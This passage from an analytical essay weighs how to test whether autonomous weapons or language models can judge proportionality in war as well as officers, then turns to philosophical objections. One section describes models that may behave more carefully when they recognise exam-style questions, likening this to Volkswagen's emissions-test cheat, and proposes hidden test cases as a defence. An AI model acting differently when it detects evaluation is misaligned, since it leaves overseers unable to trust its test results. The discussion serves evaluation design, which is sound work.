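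Kremnitzer also recommends asking what loss of our own civilians we would consider justified if the enemy attacked a similar target. Examiners could put both versions of the question to the same officers, some weeks apart, and to the same machine. If an officer accepts 100 foreign deaths but calls the attack a crime when the dead are his neighbours, his judgments are inconsistent, which examiners could not have learned from his first answer alone.

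### Errors that someone can count

In Afghanistan, American soldiers once saw people cutting grass in an area where there had been attacks on Americans. Trabucco and Heller use the case to show how a chain of small mistakes can kill. The soldiers inferred hostile intent from the earlier attacks. They took the group for men because nobody was wearing a headscarf, but the women were using theirs to carry the grass. They also mistook the sickles for guns. They killed one of the group and wounded four, all between six and seventeen years old.

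Experiments suggest that such mistakes have causes other than bad luck. Trabucco and Heller cite work by Jessica Witt and James Brockmole, who found that people who have a gun to use are more likely to see a gun in someone else's hand, and to raise their own. They also cite research on tank gunners, who become less accurate when they divide their attention between identifying targets, operating the gun and listening to their commander. A gunner who expects to meet the enemy also tends to notice whatever makes an unknown vehicle look hostile. The threat of harm can narrow what people notice and lead them to act without checking the consequences.

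These findings are about recognising people and vehicles, which the law treats separately from proportionality. They also matter for proportionality, because someone who mistakes five farmers for fighters will leave them out of the expected civilian harm, and the attack may then be terrible even if he compares that harm with the military advantage faultlessly.

Trabucco and Heller think machines will have an advantage here because they don't tire, panic or carry a gun that changes what they see. They add that a machine won't mistake a vehicle for an enemy's merely because it expects to find enemies. This is too generous, because a program that feels no fear can still pick up an expectation from its training examples. If engineers train it on pictures from a front where nearly every truck was hostile, it may well learn to call trucks hostile, even in a quiet village.

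Bo objects that there are no good statistics on how often people make targeting errors, so nobody knows what error rate a machine would have to beat. Trabucco and Heller report that misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan, and that friendly fire accounted for 27 of the 35 Bradley vehicles and Abrams tanks the Americans lost in the 1991 Gulf War. These figures don't fill the gap because they are shares of losses, and the second is high partly because the enemy destroyed so few vehicles. To calculate an error rate, one would have to know how many times crews looked at a friendly vehicle and correctly held their fire, and nobody reports those cases.

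Her objection therefore holds for the battlefield, but trials with recordings, like the navy's with the fishing boats, can produce the missing rates. The proportionality experiment provides another partial benchmark, although it measured disagreement rather than error.

### Six steps for comparing soldiers and machines

Listing the tasks is only the first of six steps in the research that Trabucco and Heller propose for each rule of humanitarian law:

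1. list the cognitive tasks that following the rule requires;
2. measure how well present machines do them;
3. project how machines might improve;
4. measure how well soldiers do them;
5. find out whether soldiers can improve;
6. map the situations in which machines would follow the rule better, and those in which soldiers would.

They do not apply the method to proportionality, but an examiner could try it on one part of that rule, such as estimating how many people are in a building. For the second and fourth steps, the examiner would ask soldiers and machines for estimates from the same photographs and reports of buildings whose occupants had been counted. The fifth step might involve training half of the soldiers for a week, then running a second round with new buildings. The map might then show that the machines did better with blocks of flats and the soldiers with markets and mosques,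 where the number of people depends on local habits.

The third step is different in kind because it concerns machines that don't exist yet, so nobody can measure their accuracy. An army that buys a weapon for its projected accuracy is relying on a forecast. Trabucco and Heller treat soldiers more sceptically at the fifth step than machines at the third. They say that methods for reducing bias mostly teach people to reason slowly, which troops under fire can't do, and they expect soldiers' limits to persist while machines improve. This may be true of a rifleman, but it is much less plausible for headquarters staff who have an hour to plan a strike and are often the ones who judge proportionality. It would be fairer to give people and machines the same time to improve and then test both again.

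### What makes a trial fair

A test comparing the judgement of a person and a machine should give both the same information, and as much time as they would have in actual use. If a drone operator has six camera feeds and a map while a program receives one compressed image, or the other way round, the examiner can't tell whether a poor result comes from bad judgement or from the information provided.

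In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons between people and machines often confuse performance with competence (roughly, capacity). One of his remedies is to put similar limits on both. A machine given a perfect photograph and unlimited time has an easier job than a soldier who glimpses the same scene through dust, so an examiner might blur the photograph or show both of them the scene for half a second. Similar limits can also make the test fairer to machines. A language model that must answer with a single number, without writing out its working, has the same disadvantage as an officer who must do the sums without paper.

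The limits a test should impose depend on the question it is meant to answer. If an army wants to know whether soldiers or machines will do better next month, it should test both the soldiers and the machines' cameras in dust, because both will encounter it. If a philosopher wants to know whether a machine could judge proportionality at all, the examiner should remove anything that interferes and test the machine at its best. The same machine might fail the first test and pass the second without contradiction.

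A fair test also needs a realistic picture of people. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for measuring other minds against an inflated idea of human performance. He had comparisons with animals in mind, but Heller makes much the same complaint about critics of autonomous weapons, who imagine a commander studying each building and thinking about the families inside. According to Just Security, an online journal of law and security, the Israeli military estimated how many civilians remained in a neighbourhood by comparing its use of mobile phones and Wi-Fi with the level before the war. If half the residents seemed to have gone, officers presumed that a building where ten people used to live now held five. They typically did not watch the building to check who was there.

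That method could be right on average and still mislead. If the ten residents were two families of five, and each family had independently either left or stayed with equal probability, there would be a one-in-four chance that all ten were at home and the same chance that nobody was. A machine in the trial might produce a much better estimate by noticing washing on a balcony. If the machine would replace officers who use the phone method, examiners should compare it with them rather than with an imaginary officer who knocks on every door.

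But beating the usual practice doesn't make a machine good enough. A forum post called *Measure What the Machine Does, Not What It Means* treats the human chain of decisions as "a baseline, not a standard". If officers using the phone method get the number of residents wrong by ten or more in 40 of 100 buildings, a machine that does so in 35 is an improvement, but its errors could still endanger the people in those 35 buildings. An army should therefore report both the result of the comparison and a maximum error rate that it set before the trial.

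The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", the denial that a machine has an ability merely because it does the task differently from people. For example, a person might tell from people's faces that a crowd is frightened, while a program might tell from how fast they are moving apart. If the program is right as often, in as wide a range of cases, its different method is no reason to give it a lower score.

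Knowing the method can still help an examiner find likely failures. A program that recognises school buses by their yellow paint will do well until it is shown a white one. An examiner who learns that the program uses the paint should add white buses to the test rather than fail it for that reason. If the program recognises those too, the worry that it depends on yellow paint was mistaken.

The examiners need testing too. They are supposed to judge a decision by what was known at the time, but knowing that an attack killed a family may make the decision look worse than it was. Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise*, designed an experiment with short written cases to test whether lay people, legal experts and people with field experience are prone to this bias. In a trial, examiners can avoid it by grading every decision before anyone learns the outcome.

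### Why the same score can mean different things

A British driving test takes about forty minutes, which is enough because the examiner can presume a great deal about the learner. The examiner doesn't check whether she knows that a child may run after a ball, or that a man in a chicken costume is still a man, because she has shown such abilities every day for years. A driverless car that did equally well on the same test would have shown much less, because its makers might never have trained it on an example of a person in a chicken costume.

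The same is true of the proportionality exam. An officer who gets 170 of 200 cases right has spent a lifetime learning that patients can't run, that people sleep at night and that a funeral draws a crowd. The exam tests what he can do with that knowledge. A model with the same score may have the knowledge too, or it may have learned patterns that happen to work in those cases. Both must show the same capacity, but the model needs to supply evidence for parts of it that examiners can reasonably take for granted in the officer.

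Models sometimes fail in ways an examiner wouldn't think to check for in people. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported one such failure in 2025, after giving moral dilemmas to several language models and a sample of Americans. Most of the models tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. People didn't have this tendency. The models are old by now and the dilemmas weren't about war, but the finding is still useful to examiners. An examiner should ask both "May the commander attack?" and "Should the commander cancel the attack?", because a model with this tendency would look cautious if asked only the first, but would let the attack go ahead if asked the second.

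An examiner can't list every oddity in advance, but she can change the wording, the setting and the kind of target, keep some kinds of case out of the training examples, and use questions written by people who want the model to fail. She also needs a lot of cases. A model that makes a serious error in one case in a hundred has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 without one, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. That error rate applies to future cases only if they resemble the 300.

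#### One error in a hundred places

Copies of a model share its mistakes. Suppose an ambulance of an unfamiliar colour drives up to each of a hundred checkpoints on the same morning. If a different officer staffs each checkpoint, and each officer independently has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking the ambulance for a threat and firing, about five ambulances will come under fire. If the same program runs all hundred checkpoints and has a 5 per cent chance of classifying ambulances of that colour as threats, the expected number is also five, but there is a 95 per cent chance that none come under fire and a 5 per cent chance that all hundred do.

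An exam scored only by the average would give the officers and the program the same mark. Someone deciding whether to deploy them needs to know about the possible loss of a hundred ambulances, which would be harder for a hospital service to survive than the loss of five.

Agreement between copies is also poor evidence that they are right. Agreement among experts is better evidence because they have thought about the question separately. Asking one program the headquarters question 234 times might produce 234 identical answers. By the measure that Statman and colleagues used, the program would be perfectly reliable and the 234 officers very unreliable, although the program might have repeated a single misjudgement.

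People's errors aren't fully independent either. Officers attend the same colleges and obey the same orders, and the differences between American and Israeli officers suggest that each group shares habits. People and machines therefore differ in how independent their errors are, which is a matter of degree. Examiners can measure this by counting how often two officers, or two different programs, both get the same case wrong.

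#### Behaviour that changes during a test

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted. On the road the cars emitted far more. Researchers had found this out by driving some of them with measuring equipment on board, without having to attribute thoughts to the cars.

A trained model could behave differently in a test even if no engineer intended it to. Exam questions tend to be tidy, complete and obviously about ethics, whereas a message from the front is full of abbreviations and may not mention the clinic until the ninth line. If the model has learned to be careful with questions that look like exam questions, its score is weak evidence of how it will handle such messages. Examiners can use real records with the outcomes removed, mix test cases into ordinary work,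 and compare the answers. Where they can inspect the program, they can also check whether it represents a case as a test.

Officers also behave better for examiners. A colonel may be more careful when he knows a lawyer is marking his answers than he is at two in the morning, but very few colonels can take on an entirely different character for exactly as long as the exam lasts.

#### Where people need more evidence

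The different histories of people and machines can also make a machine's test result more reliable than a person's. Research on stress gives reason to doubt that an officer who passes an exam in a quiet room will do as well after two nights without sleep. His examiners should test him again when he is tired, and again some months later. A program doesn't get tired, so a result from the morning still applies in the evening if its software and the information it receives are the same. An update to the software can make that result invalid immediately, so engineers have to repeat the test after any update, even one meant to change only how the program reads maps.

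An examiner can demand more evidence of one kind from machines and more of another kind from people without applying a double standard. She would apply one if she excused an officer from showing an ability she had good reason to doubt the officer had.

The amount of evidence needed also depends on where an army means to use the machine. Zając (2024), in *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate*, opposes a general ban but accepts that opponents of a ban must show that each model of weapon can comply with the law, in tests that realistically reproduce its intended use. He suspects that many designs will fail, particularly those built with machine learning, and that perhaps all of them will for a time. He expects manufacturers and armed forces to press for easier tests when that happens, and thinks keeping the tests hard may be the most important work for ethicists in this field.

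His example of an easier case is a drone that fights enemy aircraft in airspace closed to civilian traffic. It doesn't have to know about funerals or chicken costumes, because it won't encounter them there. Its examiners would mainly have to show that it recognises aircraft and stays inside the zone. The same drone would need far more testing before anyone let it fire on vehicles near a town, because its successes in the air would be weak evidence of how it would perform there.

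### The weapon, its crew and the place

A rifle that never jams in a laboratory may jam in a sandy desert, but a trained marine who keeps the sand out may still get better results there than a beginner gets in the laboratory. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* uses this example to argue that no single number between 0 and 1 can express a weapon's reliability, because reliability depends on the task, the conditions and the user.

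The article applies the point to autonomous weapons. It says a robotic rifleman would need at least a roboticist, a computer scientist, someone to load its weapons and whatever crew it takes to transport it. Their skill affects how well it works. The article also describes missiles that home in on the strongest radio source in front of them and generally can't tell a military radar from a civilian transmitter. If a commander fires such a missile where both are present and it destroys the civilian transmitter, the mistake is the commander's, because the missile did what anyone who understood it would have predicted.

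So the article recommends comparing people who use autonomous weapons with people who use other weapons, instead of comparing a machine with a person. This also meets Bo's complaint that armies mostly combine the two. A trial of that kind might give these invented results, in serious errors per hundred decisions:

| | Open country | Crowded town |
|---|---|---|
| Trained crew, ordinary weapon | 4 | 12 |
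| Trained crew, autonomous weapon | 2 | 15 |
| New crew, autonomous weapon | 7 | 30 |

Here, whether the autonomous weapon is better than people depends on the terrain and the crew's training. It is better in open country if the crew knows how to use it. In town it is worse whoever uses it, and beginners using it make more than twice as many errors as a trained crew with an ordinary weapon. An army that tested only trained crews in open country would have accurate figures but might still do great harm by sending the weapon to a city with recruits.

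The article's examples don't fully support its conclusion that one can't directly compare a machine's reliability with a person's. A patrol boat's crew can change how often its software misidentifies a fishing boat, by cleaning the lens or choosing when to switch the software on, but examiners can still show the software and the crew the same 300 recordings and count the mistakes each makes. Engineers can use the results to see which part needs work, but the navy has to test the boat and its crew together to learn what will happen at sea.

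Testing the team can also reveal a failure that would not appear if each member were tested alone. Suppose an officer working alone finds 45 of 50 hidden errors in target reports, and a program finds 46. If the officer comes to trust the program and stops reading the reports, the team will find 46 errors rather than the nearly 50 one would hope for, and it may find none on a day the program fails. An examiner can detect this by planting errors that the program is known to miss and checking whether the officer still catches them.

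## Whether the reference to humans can be removed entirely

Tests can show how consistently people and machines weigh civilian harm against military advantage, but someone must still decide how much harm is too much, and so far only humans have done so. Some philosophers think this standard has to come from humans, because human responses determine what counts as excessive. Others think that only living creatures can have good judgement, or that only people can answer to one another for what they do. Some critics of autonomous weapons argue that the law of war makes sense only for human decision-makers. If any of these views is right, a definition of moral agency that never mentions humans may leave out something essential.

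### A standard that depends on human responses

A lemon is sour because of how it tastes to us. Creatures with different tongues might find the same acid sweet, and they would not seem to be mistaken. Philosophers call properties like sourness response-dependent. According to Yates (2008) in *Response-Dependence*, a thing has such a property when another of its properties causes us to respond in a characteristic way, as the lemon's acidity does.

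Some philosophers think moral value works like this too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Sentimentalism* gives a general pattern, on which an action has a moral property *M* if and only if a subject *S*, in circumstances *C*, would respond to it with *R*. If *M* is being excessive, *R* might be the feeling that the harm is too great for what the attack achieves, *S* might be impartial people, and *C* might be their knowing what the attacker knew.

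If *S* is simply whoever happens to be alive, slavery would become right as soon as most people approved of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* points out that the natural thing to say is that people would have become worse. To avoid this problem, Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 an ideal observer who knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise normal. Another remedy, which goes back to David Wiggins, starts from the feelings people normally have now, so a later change of heart about slavery couldn't make it right. Both remedies refer to humans, because Firth's observer is normal by human standards and Wiggins starts from human feelings.

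In John McDowell's subtler version, a valuable thing merits a response as well as causing it, so a whole community could respond wrongly. McGinn explains in *Recognizing the Ground that Lies before us as Ground* that McDowell also rejects the view that the right answer in a new case is whatever the community is inclined to say.

If a theory of this kind is true, the standard of correctness refers to humans, but a being can follow a standard it had no part in setting. Suppose that in a certain village a guest should refuse tea twice and accept it the third time, and that this is polite only because of how the villagers react. A foreigner who moves there can still learn the custom, and after a year she may get it right more often than the villagers' own children.

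#### Cases nobody has responded to yet

The foreigner has had plenty of villagers to copy. One day a host offers to lend her a phone charger, which no host there has ever offered anyone. If she has only memorised the custom of refusing twice and then accepting, she will refuse the charger twice and look ridiculous. If she has worked out that the refusals let a poor host keep her tea without embarrassment, she will accept at once, because the host loses nothing by lending a charger.

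In a 1981 passage quoted in Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context*, McDowell argued that the things a value word applies to may have nothing in common that anyone could describe without using that word or a similar one. If so, an outsider would not learn to recognize new polite acts by studying a long list of examples. To understand why just those acts belong together, the outsider might need to understand politeness itself.

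But Väyrynen notes that McDowell was only removing a prejudice against this possibility. The strongest conclusion Väyrynen has seen anyone openly defend is that it may be true for all we know. He also argues that the possibility isn't limited to values. The states we call pain may have nothing in common that we could describe without psychological words, and neither may the states we call beliefs. If so, McDowell's passage gives no more reason to think machines will fail with "excessive" than with "in pain", and a tester can try machines on both.

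The claim that a being which starts by copying can never do more would also apply to human children, on some accounts of how they learn language. In *Training, Transformation and Education*, Bakhurst (2015) describes views like McDowell's, on which a child learning a first language begins by conforming to correct practice without yet having reasons for it, and gradually comes to master it rationally. Bakhurst asks how cogent this picture is. Anyone who accepts it has to allow that copying can be the first stage of understanding, and then find out how far a given machine has progressed.

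McDowell has a stronger reply, based on his 1978 claim that nobody has a virtuous person's view of a situation unless it moves their will. A con man might study the village's manners so that people will invite him in. He could judge the charger and every other new case perfectly without caring whether his hosts are embarrassed. McDowell could say that the con man knows what the villagers would say but not what hosts deserve.

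This difference matters when the villagers are wrong. Perhaps they never offer tea to one family because the grandfather was a thief. Someone who only predicts the villagers will predict that too, but someone who understands courtesy may object that the grandchildren stole nothing, and the villagers may come to agree. A tester can check whether a machine ever rejects a common verdict for a reason that people accept once they have thought about it. If an uncaring machine did this as often as caring people do, it would be hard to argue that it couldn't tell what was right, whatever else it lacked. In a reply to a critic, McDowell refers to whatever capacities someone needs to recognise goodness, which leaves open who might have them.

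A similar test works for proportionality. Suppose an army considers an attack that would injure nobody but would permanently erase a city's land records, so that 50,000 families could no longer prove they owned their homes. Few people have a settled response to this case. An examiner could record and seal the machine's verdict, then give the case to several panels with time to discuss it and hear from people who have lost their homes. On a response-dependence theory, there may be a right answer before the panels meet, because the answer depends on how suitable people *would* respond. The verdict has to stay sealed because the panels might otherwise adopt it, and then nobody could tell whether the machine had identified an existing standard or set a new one.

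If the panels disagree, there may be no right answer to judge the machine against. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this as a general problem for ideal observers, who might start from different attitudes and never converge. Choosing the panels is also difficult, because an examiner who picks "decent" people is already using a moral standard, while one who asks only for calm and well-informed people may pick some who approve of ethnic cleansing.

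In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow doubts that a machine could notice that a case is new and ask for help, arguing that judging whether an ethical question is too hard takes the same ability as answering it. That is too strong, because the foreigner can realise that nobody has told her how guests behave after a funeral, and ask, without any idea of the answer. But he is right about cases that only look familiar, and a machine that asked for help only when the words were unfamiliar would miss them.

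If a response-dependence theory is true, nobody can state the moral standard without mentioning human beings. A machine's makers would have to keep consulting people, and would need some way to tell moral progress from moral decline. But the capacity is the ability to apply that standard to cases no one has yet judged, and to notice when common opinion falls short of it. Describing this ability doesn't require saying what kind of being has it. On Kant's view, that the moral law binds every rational being, the standard wouldn't depend on human responses either.

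### Virtue and a form of life

In *Natural Goodness* (2001), the philosopher Philippa Foot compared moral goodness with the goodness of plants and animals. An oak with shallow roots is defective, because oaks need deep roots to stay upright. A wolf that eats with the pack but never joins the hunt is defective too. Foot thought that someone who breaks his promises whenever it suits him has much the same sort of defect, because human beings can't live well unless they can trust one another. Michael Thompson analysed the statements that such judgments rest on. The statement "Salmon return to the river where they hatched" is true, although most salmon die before they can do it. It describes how that kind of creature lives, and we judge individual salmon by it.

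Practical wisdom is Aristotle's name for the ability to see what one should do in particular circumstances. Groff and Symons (2023) ask whether a machine could in principle make wise judgement calls of this kind. A follower of Foot might say no, because on Foot's view practical wisdom is part of what makes someone a good human being, and a machine doesn't belong to any living kind, so it can't be a good example of one.

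Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, reject machine moral agency on Aristotelian grounds. They say a cash machine that pays out the correct amount is reliable, but it would be odd to call it honest. They use Aristotle's distinction between making and acting. A chess player aims at winning, which is separate from what sort of person she is, whereas someone who acts well aims at a good that can't be separated from being a good person. They add that machines choose means but never goals and can't depart from their algorithms. They also argue that skill in one area, such as chess, isn't enough, because moral agency covers everything a person does.

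Sison and Redín's cash machine suggests a test. If the bank reprogrammed it to keep a coin from every withdrawal, it would do so, while an honest clerk would refuse. A language-model agent in the clerk's job might refuse too. Sison and Redín could answer that it was still following its algorithm, but they could say this about any refusal. Their demand for breadth is more useful, because examiners can check how many areas of life a machine handles well. They also concede that they would not hesitate to recognise a machine with consciousness, intentionality and free will as a moral agent, or even a fully general machine that was functionally equivalent to it. So they don't require a moral agent to be human.

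Wallach and Vallor (*Moral machines*, 2020) also appeal to virtue, but don't use it to exclude machines. They argue that people can be assured of the safety of human-level AI only if it embodies something like virtue or moral character. They think the concepts engineers mostly work with, such as utility functions and preferences, have no ethical significance in themselves. They recommend embodied virtue as a long-term goal for safety research, which would make little sense if only living things could achieve it.

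#### Different virtues or none

Even if Foot is right that virtues depend on a form of life, machines might have virtues of their own. That depends on whether anything is good or bad for the machine itself. An oak needs water whether or not anyone wants the oak, while a knife needs sharpening only because people want it to cut. If a machine's faults are faults only because they disappoint its users, it can be excellent in the way a knife can, but it has no virtues in Foot's sense.

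A machine would be more like the wolf if it had to keep itself going and depended on others of its kind to do so. Cruz (2019), in *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, argues that fully general intelligence needs a body, and that AI systems with bodies would share the foundations of our morality, which he takes to be coordination, sociality and the acknowledgement of shared resources. Ten robots that shared one charging point would have a use for taking turns and keeping promises. But they might need much less courage than we do if their makers could restore any of them from a copy. The machines would also have to belong to a kind with a settled way of living. Thompson's sort of statement makes sense for salmon because they have lived in much the same way for a long time, but it isn't clear what it would describe in a model that its developers replace every few months.

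But an army can't use either answer to determine whether a machine can judge an attack. A wolf can be good as a wolf and still be bad for sheep, and the ten robots might be honest with one another about the charger while caring nothing for people. A lock protects a house without having any virtues, and a machine without virtues might likewise protect civilians very well.

The lock does only one job, however, and Wallach and Vallor have in mind systems that will face situations nobody planned for. Someone could combine their view with Foot's to argue that only a virtuous agent is safe in such situations, that only living things have virtues, and that therefore no machine is safe. This argument works only if "virtue" means the same thing in both premises. If it means a steady tendency to notice what matters and act on it, the first premise is plausible, but the second is a guess about what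 engineers can build. If it means the excellence of a living kind, the second premise may be true by definition, but the first then needs an explanation of why being alive makes an agent safer.

The remaining requirement is steadiness. A system might pass separate tests of estimating harm, finding alternatives and cancelling attacks, yet stop taking harm to civilians into account when a commander flatters it or a deadline approaches. We would say an officer who did this had a weak character. Examiners can look for the same weakness in a machine by adding unrelated pressures to cases it has already judged well.

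### Being answerable to one another

If a stranger treads on your foot, you may resent it until you learn that someone pushed him. You stop because he showed you no ill will. You also don't resent a toddler who does it on purpose, because you don't yet deal with her as you would with an adult. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson argued that we can't understand responsibility apart from such feelings and the relationships in which people expect goodwill of one another. Where those relationships aren't possible, we take what he called the objective attitude, and manage, treat or train someone instead of resenting them.

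Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, draw a similar conclusion about machines, relying more on Wittgenstein than on Strawson. We can hold someone responsible, they say, only if we can conceive of that person feeling remorse and being a suitable recipient of punishment. We must also be able to imagine feeling remorse ourselves for having blamed them unjustly. They ask what it would mean to say that something like a filing cabinet felt remorse. We use a person's face and tone of voice to distinguish remorse from irritation at the consequences. A machine has no expressive face or body of the right sort, and in their view no amount of behaviour would show that it really felt anything. They present these as claims about how our concepts work, which no experiment could overturn, and admit that the details are controversial.

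A man who is paralysed except for one eyelid could dictate an apology by blinking. His family would surely accept that he was sorry, though they could not see it in his face or hear it in his voice. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that his family know him as a human being with a past, but that would make being human part of the test. The two could instead accept that a robot with an expressive face and a breaking voice might qualify, but then behaviour would count after all. Strawson's account is less exposed to this difficulty. The toddler is as human as her parents, but she lacks the ability to take part in certain relationships, which we can describe without naming a species.

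If nobody can hold a machine responsible, it fails the half of the definition of a moral agent that requires answering for what one does. This doesn't show that it decides badly. A program that calculates drug doses for children will never feel remorse, and nobody could sensibly resent it, but it may still get the doses right more often than doctors do.

An argument from responsibility to ability has to explain how the two are connected. One possibility is that people take more care when they expect blame. An officer who knows he may have to face the victims' families might check the target twice. Examiners could test this claim about conduct by telling only half of a group of officers that a review will follow. If the warned officers did better, a machine would need some other source of the same care, such as a rule to always check twice.

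Sparrow and Flenady suggest another connection, following the philosopher Robert Brandom, who thinks that to assert something is to take on a responsibility to defend it and act accordingly. In his example, a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire doesn't really mean it, because she isn't about to grab her favourite toy and run. Sparrow and Flenady argue that if machines can't be responsible, they can't assert anything, and their output is not in itself a reason to believe or do anything. This is directly relevant to the requirement that a decision-maker give its reasons.

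A thermometer doesn't assert anything either, but a nurse has good reason to believe its reading if somebody has tested it. Sparrow and Flenady allow for this, since they hold that a machine's outputs can justify a belief or an action where people accept responsibility for them. An examiner who has checked a machine's reasons by changing the facts is like the person who tested the thermometer. She doesn't have to take the machine's word for anything, but she or someone else has to accept responsibility for the result.

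#### Respect for the people attacked

In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow argues for prohibiting autonomous weapons even if they would kill fewer noncombatants than soldiers do. He begins with Thomas Nagel's idea that even in war we must treat our enemies as persons and relate to them as one agent to another. When a robot selects the target, it can seem that no one has decided whether that person should die.

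He then raises difficulties for his own argument. One could equally regard the robot as a tool, in which case the relationship holds between the people it kills and the officer who launched it. An officer who fires a cruise missile at distant coordinates doesn't know whom she will kill either. He has argued elsewhere that autonomous weapons make it hard to hold their operators responsible, but here he suspects that argument depends on a richer idea of autonomy than the one he is using. He thinks at least some weapons in development will have no agency and will only carry out their commanders' intentions.

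So Sparrow bases his argument on what using the weapons expresses. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead man no suffering, but it is a war crime because it shows contempt for his humanity. What counts as contempt depends partly on shared attitudes, and Sparrow cites a survey that found strong hostility to licensing robots to kill. He allows that such conventions can change, so a later survey could weaken his case. Showing that a machine judges attacks well would not weaken it, because he isn't claiming here that the machine judges badly.

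The remaining claim in the argument from responsibility is that someone has to answer for each attack. A weapon might strike a wedding because of a fault that neither the officer nor the developers could have foreseen. It would then be unfair to blame the officer and pointless to blame the weapon, and the families would have nobody to hold to account. A government could require a named person to accept responsibility before every launch, but this would be fair only if that person also had the information and control needed to prevent such a strike. This is a good requirement, but it applies to how an army organises its attacks, and even a machine that judged perfectly would not satisfy it by itself.

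### A law written for human beings

Schwarz and Renic doubt that machines could comply with the law of war, but they also argue that the law was designed for humans. They say their argument rests on a fit between flawed humans and flawed law, since the law's makers knew that the people applying it would make mistakes. They conclude that it makes no sense to judge machines and people by the same standards of effectiveness, and that machines stand permanently outside the human institution of law.

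Part of this concerns who has the law's duties. Article 57 gives them to whoever plans or decides upon an attack. If a weapon chose its own target and a court found that no person had decided on that strike, it might be unclear who had a duty to cancel it. That would be a serious gap in the assignment of duties, not in ability. A judge who has just retired could decide a case as well as she did before, though her ruling would bind nobody. Legislators could close the gap by stating that whoever launches a weapon decides upon every attack it makes.

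Another part concerns limits that are left out of the rules because people supply them. A library might let visitors photocopy anything they like because copying whole books is too tedious to be worth it. A scanner that copied the entire collection overnight would break no rule but would make the policy unworkable. Schwarz and Renic accuse Heller of separating the letter of the law from its ethos, and this is one way an agent can follow the letter while violating the ethos.

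The proportionality rule may depend on human limits in a similar way, because it applies to one attack at a time. If a headquarters staff can plan ten attacks a day and each is expected to harm two civilians, the expected total is 20 a day. A system that planned 400 such attacks a day would raise the total to 800, even if it weighed each one exactly as a good officer would. This is a strong reason to add a limit on the total, but it doesn't show that the system lacks a capacity, since an army that hired forty times as many officers would create the same problem.

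Some of the law adjusts without a new rule. Attackers must take all feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends on the attacker. An officer with two minutes can look at a few photographs, but a system that could search a month of drone footage in that time would have to do so.

Sparrow offers a better reason for holding people and machines to different standards. We can demand that a soldier never kill civilians deliberately or carelessly, because he has the power and freedom not to, even if we predict that some soldiers will. Sparrow seems to think that we can only predict what a machine will do. On this view, a general who sends out machines that she predicts will commit two unlawful killings in a hundred attacks has chosen to accept those killings, whereas one who sends soldiers has relied on people who could all have done right.

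But suppose the second general knows from long experience that her soldiers will commit three attacks. She is then relying on people she has good reason to think will fail, and it would be little comfort to the third victim that the soldier could have spared him. Sparrow is right that the two cases differ in who is to blame, but that is again a point about responsibility, and it leaves open which of them judges the attacks better.

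The remaining legal argument offers reasons for changing the rules or for keeping people in charge of decisions that machines could make equally well. Human slowness might be one of these reasons if requiring an officer's approval limited the number of attacks, but it wouldn't do so automatically. People working with Project Maven may approve 80 targets an hour. At that rate, one officer could get through all 400 in five hours, so a government relying on human slowness would also have to specify how long each approval must take.
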